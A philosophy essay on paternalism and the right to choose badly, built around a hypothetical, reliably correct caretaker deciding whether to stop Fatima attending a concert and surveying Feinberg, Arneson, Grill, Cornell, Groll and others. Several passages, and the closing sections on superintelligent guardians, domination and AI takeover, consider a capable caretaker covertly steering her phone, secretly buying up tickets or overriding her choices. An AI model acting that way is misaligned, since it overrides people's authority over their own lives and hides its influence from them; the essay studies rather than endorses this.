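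This is a strong objection if the right exists to make people better off. One could reply that not every right exists for that purpose. Careless voters probably get less out of their votes than careful ones, yet few people would let experts vote on careless voters' behalf. A bad chooser may also value her say more than others value theirs, because people have been taking decisions away from her all her life. But the first reply no longer defends the right by appealing to her interests, and in the second, her attachment to having a say is one more interest for the caretaker to count.

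### Choosing as part of a good life

Arneson agrees that autonomy is a key component of a person's good, and that someone who lives under orders, leading a life others have chosen, does not live well. But he thinks "a hard coercive shove away from the bad" can sometimes improve anyone's life, and that liberals overrate voluntary choice. A lucky person may achieve much of real value without choosing very carefully, while an unlucky one may choose carefully all her life and still suffer one disaster after another.

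A caretaker that knows choosing is good for Fatima will let her pick her own flat and friends even where it could pick slightly better ones, because she would lose more by not choosing than she would gain from the better choice. It will also consider the combined effect of its interventions. Hiding her keys once may do her little harm, but managing her evenings for ten years would leave her with hardly any life of her own. Such a caretaker might rarely intervene.

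But the caretaker would leave her alone only when that was better on balance. In Feinberg's terms, she would have home rule, not sovereignty. When the caretaker did hide her keys, she could not complain that it had overlooked the value of choosing for herself, because it had counted that value and weighed it correctly.

A defender could say that the important good is being in charge, which takes more than being allowed to choose. A tenant whose landlord may walk in whenever he thinks it best does not really have a home of her own, even if he stays away for months. On this view, a caretaker that stands ready to intervene damages that good for Fatima even on days when it does nothing. This helps explain why people want a right rather than just a restrained caretaker.

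But an accurate caretaker could count this damage too. The caretaker would stop interfering altogether if being in charge were worth enough to Fatima, and otherwise continue, so her authority would still depend on how much good it did her. Some people would find being in charge a burden, and on this account they would have a weaker claim to it than she does.

### The standing of someone who sets her own ends

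Suppose instead that Fatima has the right because she can set goals and pursue them. The caretaker can't weaken that reason by proving she would do better under its care, since she sets her own goals even when they are foolish.

Immanuel Kant thought that the capacity to set ends has a worth that nothing else can match, and inferred that nobody may destroy it in herself merely to escape pain. Arneson tests this with a patient dying slowly of a painful disease, who can do nothing for himself or others except a few crossword puzzles each day. If no benefit could justify giving up that capacity, the patient would have to endure months of agony to keep solving crosswords. Arneson concludes that the capacity has great but finite value, most of which comes from what it lets people make of their lives.

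In Kant's argument, the standing that justifies the right could also be used to limit it. If the capacity to set ends is so valuable, perhaps others should protect it from its owner. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of the right has to distinguish respecting the capacity from preserving it. For example, someone who respects a novelist as the author of her manuscript would let her burn it, even though a collector might want to save it at any cost.

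Arneson compares a person to a trustee of her life, or to a sentry who may not leave his post on a whim, rather than to an author with a manuscript. He takes from the philosopher David Velleman the idea that something of value in each of us makes a claim on us, but he replaces Velleman's Kantian theory with a secular version of the sanctity of life. On this view, in all but the worst circumstances, having a life is a precious opportunity, and each person has a duty to make something worthwhile of it, for herself or for others.

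This duty separates two suicides that Arneson thinks Kant and Feinberg both fail to distinguish. The dying patient may end his life, because his opportunity has almost gone. Tom, the young man who wants to kill himself over a passing disappointment, may not, even if his choice is voluntary. Arneson thinks the same would be true of Robinson Crusoe, who has nobody else to benefit. Feinberg calls a case much like Tom's the "litmus test" for telling a paternalist from a liberal, and accepts that a liberal must let such a person go ahead.

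Edmundson (2005), in *Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"*, grants that the proposal fits our intuitions about these cases. But he argues that it commits Arneson to an "ideal-regarding" concept of a person's interests, roughly one that makes her interests depend on an ideal of how to live and not just on what she wants. Edmundson thinks the proposal may be worth accepting despite this drawback, although Feinberg believed the drawback was serious enough to make a powerful case against paternalism.

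One can also accept the duty but still deny that others may enforce it. A woman may have a duty to visit her lonely father, but her neighbours may not drive her there by force. Arneson says that people owe the duty partly to the moral community, which might give others a say. But to that extent they would be enforcing a claim of their own, not acting only for her good. In Crusoe's case nobody else has a claim, and it is much less clear who could be entitled to enforce his duty.

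Even on Arneson's view, most foolish choices don't breach the duty. He thinks a wide range of lives satisfy it, and that coercion would still be wrong in a range of disappointing lives that fall below it. Coercion might be justified only when someone fails egregiously. Fatima could plainly make something worthwhile of her life without her hearing, so this duty gives Rob no reason to hide her keys.

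None of this explains why Fatima's standing should count for so much when only she will suffer. Most people would stop her if she were about to deafen someone else, although she would be just as able to set her own ends. In *How wrong is Paternalism?* (2018), Birks argues that anyone who thinks paternalism is always wrong, all things considered, when it interferes with autonomy has to explain this difference. Reasons of well-being don't explain it, since going deaf is no less bad for someone who brought it on herself. Birks argues that reasons of autonomy don't adequately explain it either. Locking someone in a room restricts her equally whether she was going out to hurt herself or a stranger.

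Birks proposes that the difference lies in the value of holding people responsible for their choices. If Fatima chooses to take the risk and goes deaf, she is responsible for her loss in a way that a stranger who went deaf could not be responsible for theirs. This seems a promising answer to the critic, and it does not assume that she chooses well. We can hold someone responsible for a choice only if we let her make it, even when it is a bad one.

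But Birks also argues, plausibly, that the reason to hold someone responsible for a loss of well-being does not necessarily defeat the reasons for preventing the loss. A parent who lets a grown son live with a bad investment is treating him as responsible, but one who watches him lose his house, his savings and his marriage may be taking the principle too far. An account based on standing or responsibility can explain why a person keeps the right even when the caretaker is correct, but it would need a further argument to show that no benefit could ever outweigh the right.

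### Whether the right can be absolute

Malm (2005) emphasises in *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* that Feinberg thought no benefit could justify overriding a person's right to choose badly. A balancing strategy would instead weigh the harm prevented against the intrusion. Shafer-Landau's *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2005) also questions Feinberg's absolute view.

Arneson's main argument is that every right protects some interest, and that violations of the same right can damage that interest to very different degrees. A thief who takes a spare shirt button violates a property right, but the owner loses little. Someone who shoots a man falling from a skyscraper violates his right not to be killed, but may take only a couple of seconds of life from him. Paternalistic laws vary just as widely. A seat-belt law and a theocracy that regulates every important choice both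 override people's judgement about their own lives, but the theocracy takes away far more. Arneson thinks we should infringe the right when the intrusion is slight and the good at stake is enormous.

A defender of the right might object that it does not protect an interest, so we should not judge an intrusion by how much an interest suffers. However small the intrusion, the button still belongs to its owner and the evening to Fatima. This is a good reason to think that small intrusions can wrong people, but Arneson need not deny that, since he argues only that a right can give way. To show that it can't, the defender would have to explain why a trivial breach of standing should matter more than a ruined life, which takes more than pointing out that the breach is real.

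The dispute over hunting clothes shows how difficult it is to reject paternalism in every case. Many people would accept a law requiring anyone walking in the woods during hunting season to wear bright red. Feinberg looks for non-paternalistic reasons to support it: some walkers won't know the danger, the public may have to pay for treating the wounded, and a hunter who shoots somebody by accident will suffer for it.

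Arneson imagines a case in which none of these reasons applies. Everyone knows the danger, and the walkers who don't wear red are young people who enjoy flamboyant risks. They must buy insurance that covers their injuries. The hunters take reasonable care and would feel no guilt if they shot a walker. Arneson still finds the law obviously sensible, and he thinks the harm to the walkers themselves is enough to justify it.

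Opponents of the law can fairly suspect that this confidence comes from real woods, where some walkers are ignorant and hunters do mind killing people. If we imagine walkers who all know exactly what they are doing and love it, they resemble mountaineers, and most people would not ban mountaineering. But wearing red is a much smaller burden than staying off mountains, so the comparison doesn't show that the law is wrong. It suggests that people judge such laws partly by how much they take away, as Arneson would expect.

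Feinberg also has little reason to dismiss the case as far-fetched, because he says he is looking for valid principles, not merely useful policies, and a single clear counterexample refutes a principle that has no exceptions. Anyone who tests the right against a perfectly accurate caretaker has also already accepted the use of far-fetched examples.

Arneson also traces some of Feinberg's confidence to Feinberg's theory of what is good for people. For Feinberg, a person's good depends on her basic desires. If she wants above all to count the blades of grass on courthouse lawns, then doing so is her good. Arneson suggests that putting a person's right to choose ahead of her good seems a smaller sacrifice if her good is only the satisfaction of whatever she happens to want, and may seem a much larger one if there are worthwhile things she could fail to want.

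Feinberg could reply that his argument from ownership does not mention any theory of the good, so Fatima's life would belong to her whether her good lay in getting what she wants or in achieving something worthwhile. This reply is not fully reassuring, because the absolute right can cause trouble even when people are right about their own good.

### Four arguments that accept people's own view of their good

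In *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons* (2010), Grill assumes throughout that people are right about what is good for them. He reads Feinberg as holding that a person's own good is an invalid reason for limiting that person's liberty, meaning that it has no influence on whether the act is right. The exclusionary reasons that Van Oosterum finds in Groll and Enoch are different because they forbid people to act on a consideration without making it invalid.

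Invalidating a reason also differs from ranking liberty above welfare. In a strict ranking, a lower consideration can still break a tie between higher ones, but an invalid reason can't. Invalidation can produce a pattern that no strict ranking allows. Preventing harm to others can outweigh Fatima's liberty. When nobody's liberty is at stake, preventing a serious harm to Fatima can outweigh preventing a slight harm to others. Yet preventing harm to Fatima can never outweigh her liberty.

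Grill's opening argument changes the details of Mill's bridge example. The woman about to cross is calm, intelligent and well informed about the bridge's general condition, but she has miscalculated, and people who have studied it more thoroughly are confident that it will collapse. Her choice is highly voluntary by the usual measures. So if her own good is an invalid reason for stopping her, they should let her walk to her death. Grill thinks this is plainly wrong. Feinberg requires riskier choices to be more voluntary, so he can say that hers is not voluntary enough, but Grill replies that even the tiniest defect in a decision can lead to disaster.

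Feinberg can do better than raise the threshold by asking whether she has voluntarily chosen this particular risk, not how well she scores overall. She has chosen to cross the bridge but not to risk falling from it, so people may stop her and tell her what they know. This resolves the bridge case but not the difficulty about people like the smoker, who are confident and wrong.

Requiring more voluntariness for riskier choices creates another problem. Grill compares a carefully planned philosophical suicide with a game of Russian roulette among five people. Each player is only a fifth as likely to die as the person planning suicide, so Feinberg would require less voluntariness for the game. Grill finds this absurd because it ignores whether the liberty at stake is worth anything. Feinberg could avoid this result with a fixed threshold, but he would still be assessing how people choose without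 considering what the choice means to them.

In another case, a woman is about to voluntarily attempt a spectacular stunt that endangers her health and poses a small risk to a passer-by. To use invented numbers, suppose her liberty counts for 10 against stopping her, while the danger to the passer-by counts for 8 in favour and the danger to her own health for 3. The dangers total 11, so she should not go ahead. If her own good is not a valid reason to stop her, only the 8 remains, and others should let her perform. Yet she may agree that her health counts for exactly 3 and is a proper reason to stop her, and object only because she thinks others exaggerate the danger to the passer-by.

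The best reply is that people can control how others use their good. If she is content for others to count her health as a reason, she can permit it, and then they violate no right by doing so. If she forbids it, she is like Groll's patient, who wanted her refusal to settle the matter. That makes the result less strange than Grill suggests. But it doesn't help Feinberg's own doctrine, which makes her good an invalid reason whatever she says. An awkward case lies in between, where she believes her health is a valid reason but hasn't given anyone permission to use it.

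Grill then asks about people in their early teens. Most of us think we may sometimes coerce them for their own good, but also that their liberty matters, so we weigh the two. He sees no reason to treat adults differently. An adult's liberty may be worth more, and interfering with her may bring smaller benefits, but we can allow for both by changing the weights. Neither difference shows why her good should stop counting altogether once she chooses well enough.

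*The Duty Against Paternalism* offers liberals a different reply by treating freedom, rather than autonomy, as the liberal ideal. Children, animals and people who cannot reason well can all be free, so even their defective choices deserve protection. We protect freedom by intervening in a creature's life only with its consent. The belief that we may act paternalistically towards those who cannot consent comes from concern for consequences, not from liberalism. On this view, liberals were wrong to think that a teenager's liberty lacked special protection.

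That reply is consistent, but accepting it means giving up a firm belief about teenagers to keep one about adults. One could appeal to authority instead. Parents have authority over their children, but nobody has the same authority over an adult. The important change at adulthood may therefore be the end of that authority rather than a sudden increase in the value of liberty. Grill would ask what justifies this change, since people's abilities grow gradually. A defender could answer that everyone above some level of ability has equal standing, but that would explain why adults have a right without explaining why their good stops being a valid reason to interfere.

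Grill's remaining argument concerns someone who is trying to kill herself. While her choice is slightly too involuntary, others have overwhelming reason to stop her, but if learning one more small fact takes her past the threshold of voluntariness, they suddenly have overwhelming reason not to. Grill calls this a jump in justifiability. Defenders of the threshold can point to the standard of proof in a criminal trial, where a little more evidence can mean the difference between freedom and prison. Grill accepts that we sometimes have to draw lines. Courts need one because they have to reach a verdict, but a theory that simply weighs the reasons for and against interfering doesn't.

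The best repair, which he recommends to his opponents, is to make a person's good less valid as her choice becomes more voluntary. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that saving her life counts for 100, her liberty counts for 40, and her good loses influence in proportion to how voluntary her choice is. When her choice is half voluntary, saving her counts for 50, so others should stop her. At 60 per cent the two are tied at 40, and above that others should leave her alone. This removes the jump, but a perfectly voluntary choice would still reduce her good to nothing, so the repair does not help with the stunt.

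Grill's arguments do not rule out a right to choose badly. He thinks we should very often let people make their own mistakes, and he urges liberals to explain why liberty sometimes outweighs a strong reason to help someone. He denies only that liberty outweighs this reason by making the person's good irrelevant. Cholbi is much more sympathetic to the complaint against paternalism, but also thinks it would be remarkable if even an enormous benefit could never justify paternalism.

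### How a right of finite weight behaves

A right can be strong without being absolute. Suppose a caretaker is considering one intervention in a woman's life. In invented numbers, the woman gains 100 if the caretaker is right and loses 60 if the caretaker is wrong. Both figures include her annoyance and whatever choosing for herself was worth to her. Her right not to have the caretaker decide counts for 50.

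If the caretaker is right with probability *p*, the expected gain is 100*p* − 60(1 − *p*), or 160*p* − 60. This gain must exceed 50 to outweigh the right.

| Chance that the caretaker is right | Expected gain | Right with a weight of 50 | Absolute or exclusionary right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36 | The right prevails | The right prevails |
| 68.75% | 50 | Exactly balanced | The right prevails |
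| 99% | 98.4 | The gain outweighs the right | The right prevails |

A caretaker who is 60 per cent reliable should leave her alone, even though interfering would probably do her good. Someone who cared only about her welfare would interfere at any reliability above 37.5 per cent, because the expected gain is then above zero. At 99 per cent, the gain outweighs the right by 48.4. The right still counts for 50, so she has the same complaint as before, and the caretaker may owe her an apology. An absolute or exclusionary right would rule out interfering at every level of reliability, because the gain would not count against it.

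Greater accuracy doesn't always justify a caretaker in overriding a finite right. If the right counted for 50 and the benefit were 40 instead of 100, even a caretaker that was certain to be right wouldn't be justified in overriding it. So a caretaker could be perfectly right about many small matters, such as what someone should eat or read, without being justified in deciding any of them.

Grill also considers discounting a person's good, a compromise that makes the right harder to outweigh. If only half the gain counts, the gain from the caretaker at 99 per cent is weighted at 49.2, slightly less than the right. Grill thinks any discount will give the wrong answer in some cases, though milder discounts face fewer and less convincing counterexamples.

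The right's weight need not be 50 in every case. It should presumably be lower against a seat-belt law than against a law about whom to marry, as Arneson's comparison with a theocracy suggests. It also depends on what justifies the right. If the right exists only to prevent interference by people who would make things worse, its weight should fall as the caretaker becomes more reliable, until she has hardly any complaint at 99 per cent. If the right matters only because choosing is good for her, the gain already includes that good, and adding 50 would count it twice. The weight stays at 50 however reliable the caretaker is only if the right rests on something other than her welfare, such as her standing or her responsibility for her own life.

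Nobody has a way to measure how much weight a right to choose badly has. The caretaker can be right about what is good for someone and how well she would choose, and still not know how much her right counts. It could know that she would gain 98.4 from interference and still be wrong to interfere, because it valued her right at 50 when the right was worth 120.

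## How each account judges a reliably correct caretaker

A caretaker has to weigh a person's complaint against the good it would do her only if she has a complaint, and whether she has one depends partly on how it acts. Suppose that it is right about Fatima's hearing and about how she looks after it. She is competent, has heard what the doctors said and means to see Napalm Death without earplugs. The caretaker could do any of six things:

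1. Force: it locks her in her flat until the concert is over.
2. Withholding: it refuses to lend her its car, for the sake of her hearing.
3. Removing a temptation: it knows that she finds it hard to turn down a ticket, so it buys the last ones before she sees them and tells nobody.
4. Steering: without her knowledge, it arranges what she sees on her phone so that a film showing the same evening catches her eye first. She can still go to the concert.
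5. Advice: it tells her, truthfully and unasked, how likely she is to go deaf.
6. Request: it keeps her at home because last month she freely asked it to, if she ever set out without earplugs.

In the table, "wrong" means wrong in one respect, even though the caretaker is right about the person in their care. "Own" marks a verdict based on what the philosopher has said about acts of that kind, and "inferred" marks one that seems to follow from the account. Quong's row gives the verdicts he would want, although his argument for them seems to fail when the caretaker's judgment is true.

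| Account | Force | Withholding | Removing a temptation | Steering | Advice | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quong | Wrong (inferred) | Wrong (own) | Wrong (inferred) | Wrong (inferred) | Usually not wrong (inferred) | Probably not wrong (inferred) |
| Cornell | Wrong if it implies general superiority (own) | Wrong if it conveys an insult (inferred) | Depends on who does it (own); not wrong if nobody finds out (inferred) | Wrong if it shows (own); not wrong if nobody finds out (inferred) | Wrong if presumptuous or relentless (own) | Not wrong (inferred) |
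| Feinberg | Wrong (own) | Not wrong (inferred) | Not wrong (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) | Not wrong (inferred) | Not wrong (own) |
| Shiffrin | Wrong (own) | Wrong (own) | Wrong (own) | Wrong (own) | Not wrong (own) | Not wrong (inferred) |
| Groll (2018) | Wrong (own) | Wrong (own) | Wrong (inferred) | Wrong (inferred) | Not wrong if presumably welcome (inferred) | Not wrong (own) |
| Parry | Wrong (inferred) | Probably wrong (inferred) | Wrong (inferred) | Wrong (inferred) | Usually not wrong (inferred) | Not wrong (inferred) |

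### When force might be acceptable

Cornell is the only one of the six who finds nothing wrong with some uses of force. In *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, he says that the husband who carries his wife off sailing would look much worse if he were often meddlesome or patronising. Couples may consent to limited coercion, he says, but it is a mistake or a fiction to think that coercion is appropriate only with some implied consent. His defence of the husband therefore doesn't depend on the wife having agreed to such things when she married. On Groll's account, the husband does need some authorisation, because without it he has taken charge of something that belongs to his wife. So Cornell and Groll can agree about the husband and still disagree about a close friend who has no reason to think that such an intervention would be welcome.

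Another of Cornell's cases combines force with removing a temptation. Two friends who smoke have often planned to quit together and failed. They arrange a two-week fishing trip in northern Canada, and one of them secretly removes the cigarettes they packed. He admits it only after the plane has taken off. Cornell thinks this friend may be acting permissibly, but that the case would look substantially different if he weren't a smoker too.

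A smoker who interferes with another smoker's habit presumably doesn't seem to be claiming to run his own life better. A caretaker with no cravings lacks that excuse, so the same interference would be more objectionable on Cornell's theory. This fits the idea that the insult lies in implied superiority, but it would also mean, oddly, that a caretaker with a weakness like Fatima's could more easily justify locking her in, although she would lose just as much of her evening. Cornell limits this consequence by adding that nobody may shackle another person merely because he has shackled himself too.

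### Withholding one's own car

The accounts disagree most sharply about the case in which Rob hides the keys to his own car. Groll thinks Feinberg would probably say that Rob does nothing paternalistic or problematic, because he doesn't limit Fatima's liberty and so doesn't interfere with her. Groll cites an objection from Peter Vallentyne, who wrote on the libertarian view of paternalism, that such cases are paternalistic but violate no right.

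Fatima's complaint is unusual because she has no right to the car, only a right that the caretaker not use its control of the car to manage her good without her agreement. That right may seem minor if the caretaker refuses her once. It matters more if she depends on the caretaker for a car, money and a phone, because the caretaker could then decide most of what she does by refusing selectively, without ever touching anything she owns.

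Cornell rejects the view that motives matter, but he explains why people hold it with the example of a host who doesn't serve dessert because he thinks his guests are getting a little overweight. This seems quite paternalistic, but it wouldn't if the host were only saving money. On Cornell's own theory, the verdict should depend on what the guests can reasonably take the missing dessert to mean.

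Turner illustrates a consequence of Cornell's theory with two governments that ban smoking in public places to protect non-smokers. One is known for looking after people for their own good, and the other for leaving them alone. On Cornell's theory, only the first government's ban is paternalistic, although the bans and the reasons for them are identical. Likewise, a caretaker known for managing people might insult Fatima by keeping its car because it needs the car that evening, while a caretaker with no such reputation could refuse her the car to protect her ears without insulting anyone. It is hard to believe that her complaint depends so heavily on what other people have come to expect of the caretaker.

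Parry's verdict depends on which version of his view one applies. The earlier version, as *Paternalism and Exclusion* presents it, limits only what the caretaker may cite as a justification, and people don't usually need a justification for keeping their own car. The LSE summary of the 2026 paper refers to failing to consult someone adequately, which seems to cover the caretaker whether or not a justification is needed, so the table has "probably wrong".

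### Steering and the last tickets

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein would regard steering as one of the mildest of the six acts. They defend "libertarian paternalism", which uses nudges. A nudge changes how options are presented in a way that predictably alters what people choose, without forbidding any option or making it much more expensive. Their best-known example is a cafeteria that displays healthy food where diners will see it first. They think this is much less objectionable than a ban because diners can still choose something else.

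Cornell disagrees. He imagines the cafeteria putting up signs that explain why it arranged the food this way, and he doubts they would satisfy the critics. The diners would know what the cafeteria was doing and could eat what they liked, but they might still feel treated as unable to choose their own lunch.

A sign telling Fatima that the caretaker had put the film first would give her back some control over her evening, because she could scroll past it. On Cornell's theory, the sign would also create the insult, because an arrangement that nobody notices conveys nothing. Most people would want to know, which suggests that they care more about control than about insult.

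Feinberg's position on steering is difficult to work out. Turner distinguishes coercion from nudging using the husband who wants his wife to work less. If he moves her stationery so that she can't find it, Turner calls that coercion because it makes working harder. If he turns her desk to face the window, knowing this will make her more likely to want to go outside, he merely nudges her. Feinberg's right clearly forbids others to prevent Fatima from acting on her decision, but putting a film at the top of a list doesn't prevent her from doing anything.

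A defender of Feinberg could reply that the right Feinberg describes protects voluntary choice, and that if the caretaker keeps the concert out of Fatima's mind, she hasn't chosen the film over it. That seems right if the caretaker hides the concert so well that she never thinks of it. It seems too strong if she sees both and the film catches her eye first, because something has to come first on any list. If the list had come out in the same order by chance, she would have no complaint. So she must be objecting to the caretaker's reason for the order, which matters on Shiffrin's and Groll's accounts but not on Feinberg's.

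The tickets are an easier case. The right Feinberg describes doesn't cover them, just as it doesn't cover the car. On Shiffrin's, Groll's and Parry's accounts, the caretaker has taken over something that was Fatima's to manage, and her trouble resisting tickets doesn't justify this.

### When true advice goes too far

None of the accounts should make it wrong to tell people the truth about their health. Even Quong's definition allows telling people what they don't know. Fatima has already heard the doctors, but the caretaker could still add to what she knows by giving her a more exact estimate of the risk. If it tells her the same thing every morning, though, it presumably doubts that she can draw the right conclusion without help.

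Cornell's closest case is a smoker whose best friend insists that quitting is the smoker's own choice. The friend tapes pictures of the smoker's children to his cigarette packets and emails him photographs of ruined organs. He has started to call the children "the poor little orphans-to-be". He demands that the smoker always ask permission to smoke around him, though he never refuses. He owns the local pharmacy, where he charges the smoker triple for cigarettes and puts the extra money into a scholarship fund for the children.

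Cornell thinks this friend is almost surely treating the smoker unacceptably. The prices and the demand for permission go beyond advice, but the photographs may be accurate. So it can be objectionable to keep pressing true information on someone who already has it. Shiffrin could agree, because she excuses only reasoning with someone, and the friend is no longer doing that by the tenth photograph.

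The right that Groll describes seems to forbid even a single warning given only for Fatima's good and without her authorisation, but he can answer that people normally presume such help is welcome. If she says she doesn't want to hear another word about her ears, the caretaker can no longer presume this, and the next reminder wrongs her. That seems right for reminders, but less so for new information. Suppose a test shows that tonight's concert would leave her completely deaf by morning. Many people would think the caretaker ought to tell her once, whatever she has said. Groll could reply that she probably didn't mean her request to cover this, or that it does but the stakes outweigh her right.

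Advice also becomes harder to distinguish from steering as the adviser becomes more capable. A friend who warns Fatima can't be sure how she will react. A caretaker that can predict her response to every true sentence could choose the one that will keep her at home and say it when she is tired. It would have told her nothing false, but her own judgment would have played very little part in her decision. An honest adviser would at least also tell her the truths that favour going, such as that the band may never tour again.

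### Acting on her request

Fatima asked the caretaker to keep her at home because she thinks her willpower will fail. The caretaker does so for her own good, and because it thinks the same. Her free request seems to remove the complaint, but Quong's definition of paternalism has no condition about consent, so read literally it counts this as paternalistic. A better reading is that managing one's life includes arranging for help. Fatima foresaw the problem and dealt with it, so the caretaker can act on her request without judging that she can't manage.

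The case is harder if Fatima changes her mind at the front door. If she is still competent, the caretaker has to choose between two of her decisions. Feinberg thought the Russian socialist's wife had a duty to hold her husband to his promise, which suggests that Fatima's earlier decision can bind her. On Groll's account, the answer depends on what she authorised. People can usually withdraw a permission, as when a patient tells the dentist to stop. But Fatima may have asked for help because she expected to protest, and may have told the caretaker to ignore her if she did.

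Knowing exactly what she meant by her request could show the caretaker which of her two decisions should prevail. If she meant the caretaker to ignore her at the door, it has her authority to keep her in, though one might still doubt that a person can give away the power to change her mind. If she meant only that it should remind her and ask whether she was sure, it must let her go. Knowing that she would be better off at home doesn't settle the question, because both decisions were hers and she was entitled to make either one badly.

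### How far a complaint reaches and how well it lasts

On Feinberg's account, Fatima's right holds however accurate the caretaker is, but it clearly covers only one of the five acts she didn't ask for, the use of force. A caretaker that knew her very well would be least likely to use force, because it could keep her away from most concerts by lending, buying and arranging things.

Malcolm's purchases of his brother Angus's cigarettes are better evidence that Feinberg's boundary is too narrow than an example of de Marneffe's that Cornell quotes. Malcolm is right about Angus, and Angus still seems to have something to complain about. In de Marneffe's example, a government offers gay and lesbian citizens free psychotherapy to change their sexual orientation, believing that this will make them happier. The policy takes away no options, yet it is plainly paternalistic and offensive. But much of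 the offence comes from the government's false and contemptuous idea of what would be good for these people, so the example shows little about a caretaker that is right.

An account based on insult covers more acts than one based on liberty, since people can feel slighted by an offer, a refusal or a piece of advice. Turner suggests that people mind others acting on a low opinion of them both because they dislike being thought badly of and because they suspect the opinion is mistaken. When the caretaker is right, the suspicion is unfounded. The dislike remains, but it alone doesn't show that anyone has wronged them. Quong's complaint therefore applies to nearly every unrequested act, but becomes much weaker as the caretaker's judgment improves.

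Cornell's version is weakened less by the caretaker's reliability, because it doesn't require the message to be false. But it no longer applies once the caretaker predicts Fatima well enough to act without her noticing.

The rights over one's own good that Groll and Parry defend cover the car, the tickets, the steering and the locked door, and being right is no defence in any of these cases. Shiffrin's account covers nearly as much, and its objection about control still applies when the caretaker is right, though she assumes the domain on which that objection depends. The main drawback of a right over one's own good is that ordinary kindness then needs some kind of permission, which friends can usually presume.

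This burden may be lighter for an unfamiliar kind of caretaker, because no customs govern what it may do for people's good. Unlike an old friend, it can't assume that Fatima would welcome a surprise, so it would have to ask her what she wants help with. That would rule out some pleasant surprises, but it is a much smaller burden than asking one's husband for permission to make him a cup of tea.

One could also combine complaints, appealing to Feinberg's right against force where the caretaker uses force and to some form of insult or disrespect where it doesn't. Groll doubts that such a mixture could support his claim that hard paternalism always violates a right. If hard paternalism violated different rights in different cases, it would be remarkable if every case violated at least one. But someone who believes only that paternalism is often wrong doesn't need a single explanation. She would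 have to accept that Fatima may have no complaint when an accurate and discreet caretaker withholds its car or buys the last tickets.

### Guardians more capable than the people they look after

Philosophers of paternalism mostly discuss friends, doctors and governments. Some writers on superintelligence (artificial intelligence far more capable than any person) have considered a guardian more like the reliably correct caretaker, but they usually imagine it as a ruler. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds, then asks what happens to six requirements for acceptable authority if a superintelligent agent governs within a limited remit.

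In Rost's analysis, the agent fails four of the six requirements. Better institutions might fix two of these failures by keeping the agent within its remit and making the arrangement resilient. The other two need new theory, because citizens couldn't follow the agent's reasons or escape its domination. The result is less damning than it sounds, since Rost treats every requirement as necessary and admits that existing bodies such as central banks don't meet all six perfectly.

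Part of this discussion repeats the dispute about Mill's best-judge argument on a larger scale. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued against government by guardians on the grounds that no group of people had the knowledge and virtue it would require. Rost points out that a superintelligent agent might appear to have the knowledge, which raises the question of whether Dahl's objection was to guardianship or only to human guardians. The philosopher David Estlund's objection applies even if the guardian knows best. He calls inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy." On this view, the caretaker's being right isn't enough to show that the caretaker is in charge, but Estlund's objection doesn't show that Fatima is in charge either.

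Joseph Raz's theory of authority is much more favourable to an accurate guardian. According to Raz, an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people comply with reasons they already have. If Fatima has good reason to protect her hearing, the theory seems to give a caretaker authority over her precisely because the caretaker is right. But Rost notes that people needn't understand the authority's reasoning but must be able to assess its record for themselves. Fatima might find that hard, because each time the caretaker kept her at home she would see what she had missed but not the damage to her ears that it had prevented.

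This gives her a further complaint, that she had no way of knowing whether the caretaker was right. The complaint holds even when the caretaker is right, but good enough evidence would answer it. If independent audiologists confirmed every one of the caretaker's predictions, her only remaining objection would be that the evening was hers.

Rost finds the theory of fiduciaries the most favourable to a superintelligent guardian. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must act in people's interests. They need not have chosen him, but the arrangement must be revocable. Groll would require more where a competent adult's own good is concerned. The caretaker would need Fatima's authorisation to begin, even if she could dismiss it later.

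Being much less capable than the guardian also matters less in personal decisions than in government. Citizens can't challenge a budget unless they understand it well enough to say what is wrong with it. But Fatima can refuse help with her hearing just by saying no, without matching the caretaker's knowledge of ears or even disputing it, as long as the caretaker treats her refusal as decisive.

### Living at the caretaker's discretion

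Suppose the caretaker does none of the six things. It thinks well of Fatima and leaves her evenings alone, but it controls her door, her money and her phone, and could stop her from going out. She might object that she goes to concerts only because it lets her.

Philip Pettit, a political philosopher in the republican tradition, would call this domination. Rost explains that Pettit defines people as free when no agent has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, whether or not the agent ever uses it. Rost concludes that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate citizens who could not effectively contest its actions.

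Some power over people is harmless. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the players train and which positions they play. The players agree to this, and the coach uses the power to develop their skills, so it would be misleading to say that the coach disempowers them. Bales reserves "domination" for illegitimate power over others, and distinguishes having such power from using it. That distinction still applies to a benevolent caretaker, but the paper's predictions don't, because they assume AI systems that don't care whether humans flourish.

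Domination is a third kind of objection because it is about what the caretaker is able to do. Fatima can make it without showing that the caretaker thinks badly of her or treats her disrespectfully, as a complaint of insult requires, or that it has done anything in her domain, as a complaint of trespass requires. The caretaker needn't be a paternalist either, since an agent with the same power that cared only about getting work out of her would also dominate her.

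A paternalist doesn't have to dominate anyone, either. When Rob hides Fatima's keys, he may have wronged her that evening, but she isn't under his power, because she can call a taxi, tell their friends or stop seeing him.

It is less clear whether the complaint of domination still applies when the caretaker is right. Bales suggests that power may be illegitimate partly because its holder could use it against people's interests or without responding to them. A caretaker that is right about Fatima's good could still do this, since it might know what is good for her and not care. If its makers had built it so that it could act only for her good, this objection would be much weaker. The objection about control would remain, because she would still have no say in how the caretaker used its power.

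Pettit's idea can seem too demanding, since any agent far stronger than everyone else might dominate people just by existing. Bales acknowledges that sceptics may deny that unused power disempowers anybody. It is also odd to say that the caretaker has wronged Fatima if it has done nothing and didn't choose to be so powerful. Her complaint may be against the people who gave it control of her door, or she may have a complaint against the caretaker only if it could give up that control and doesn't.

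The caretaker can avoid insulting Fatima by being tactful, and avoid trespassing by asking her first, but it can't stop dominating her by behaving well. It would have to give up some of its power or let her control that power, perhaps with a switch that turns the caretaker off. But having a switch wouldn't mean she had authorised the caretaker to manage her evenings, so buying the last tickets could still wrong her. If she never found out about the tickets, she also wouldn't know she had a reason to use the switch.
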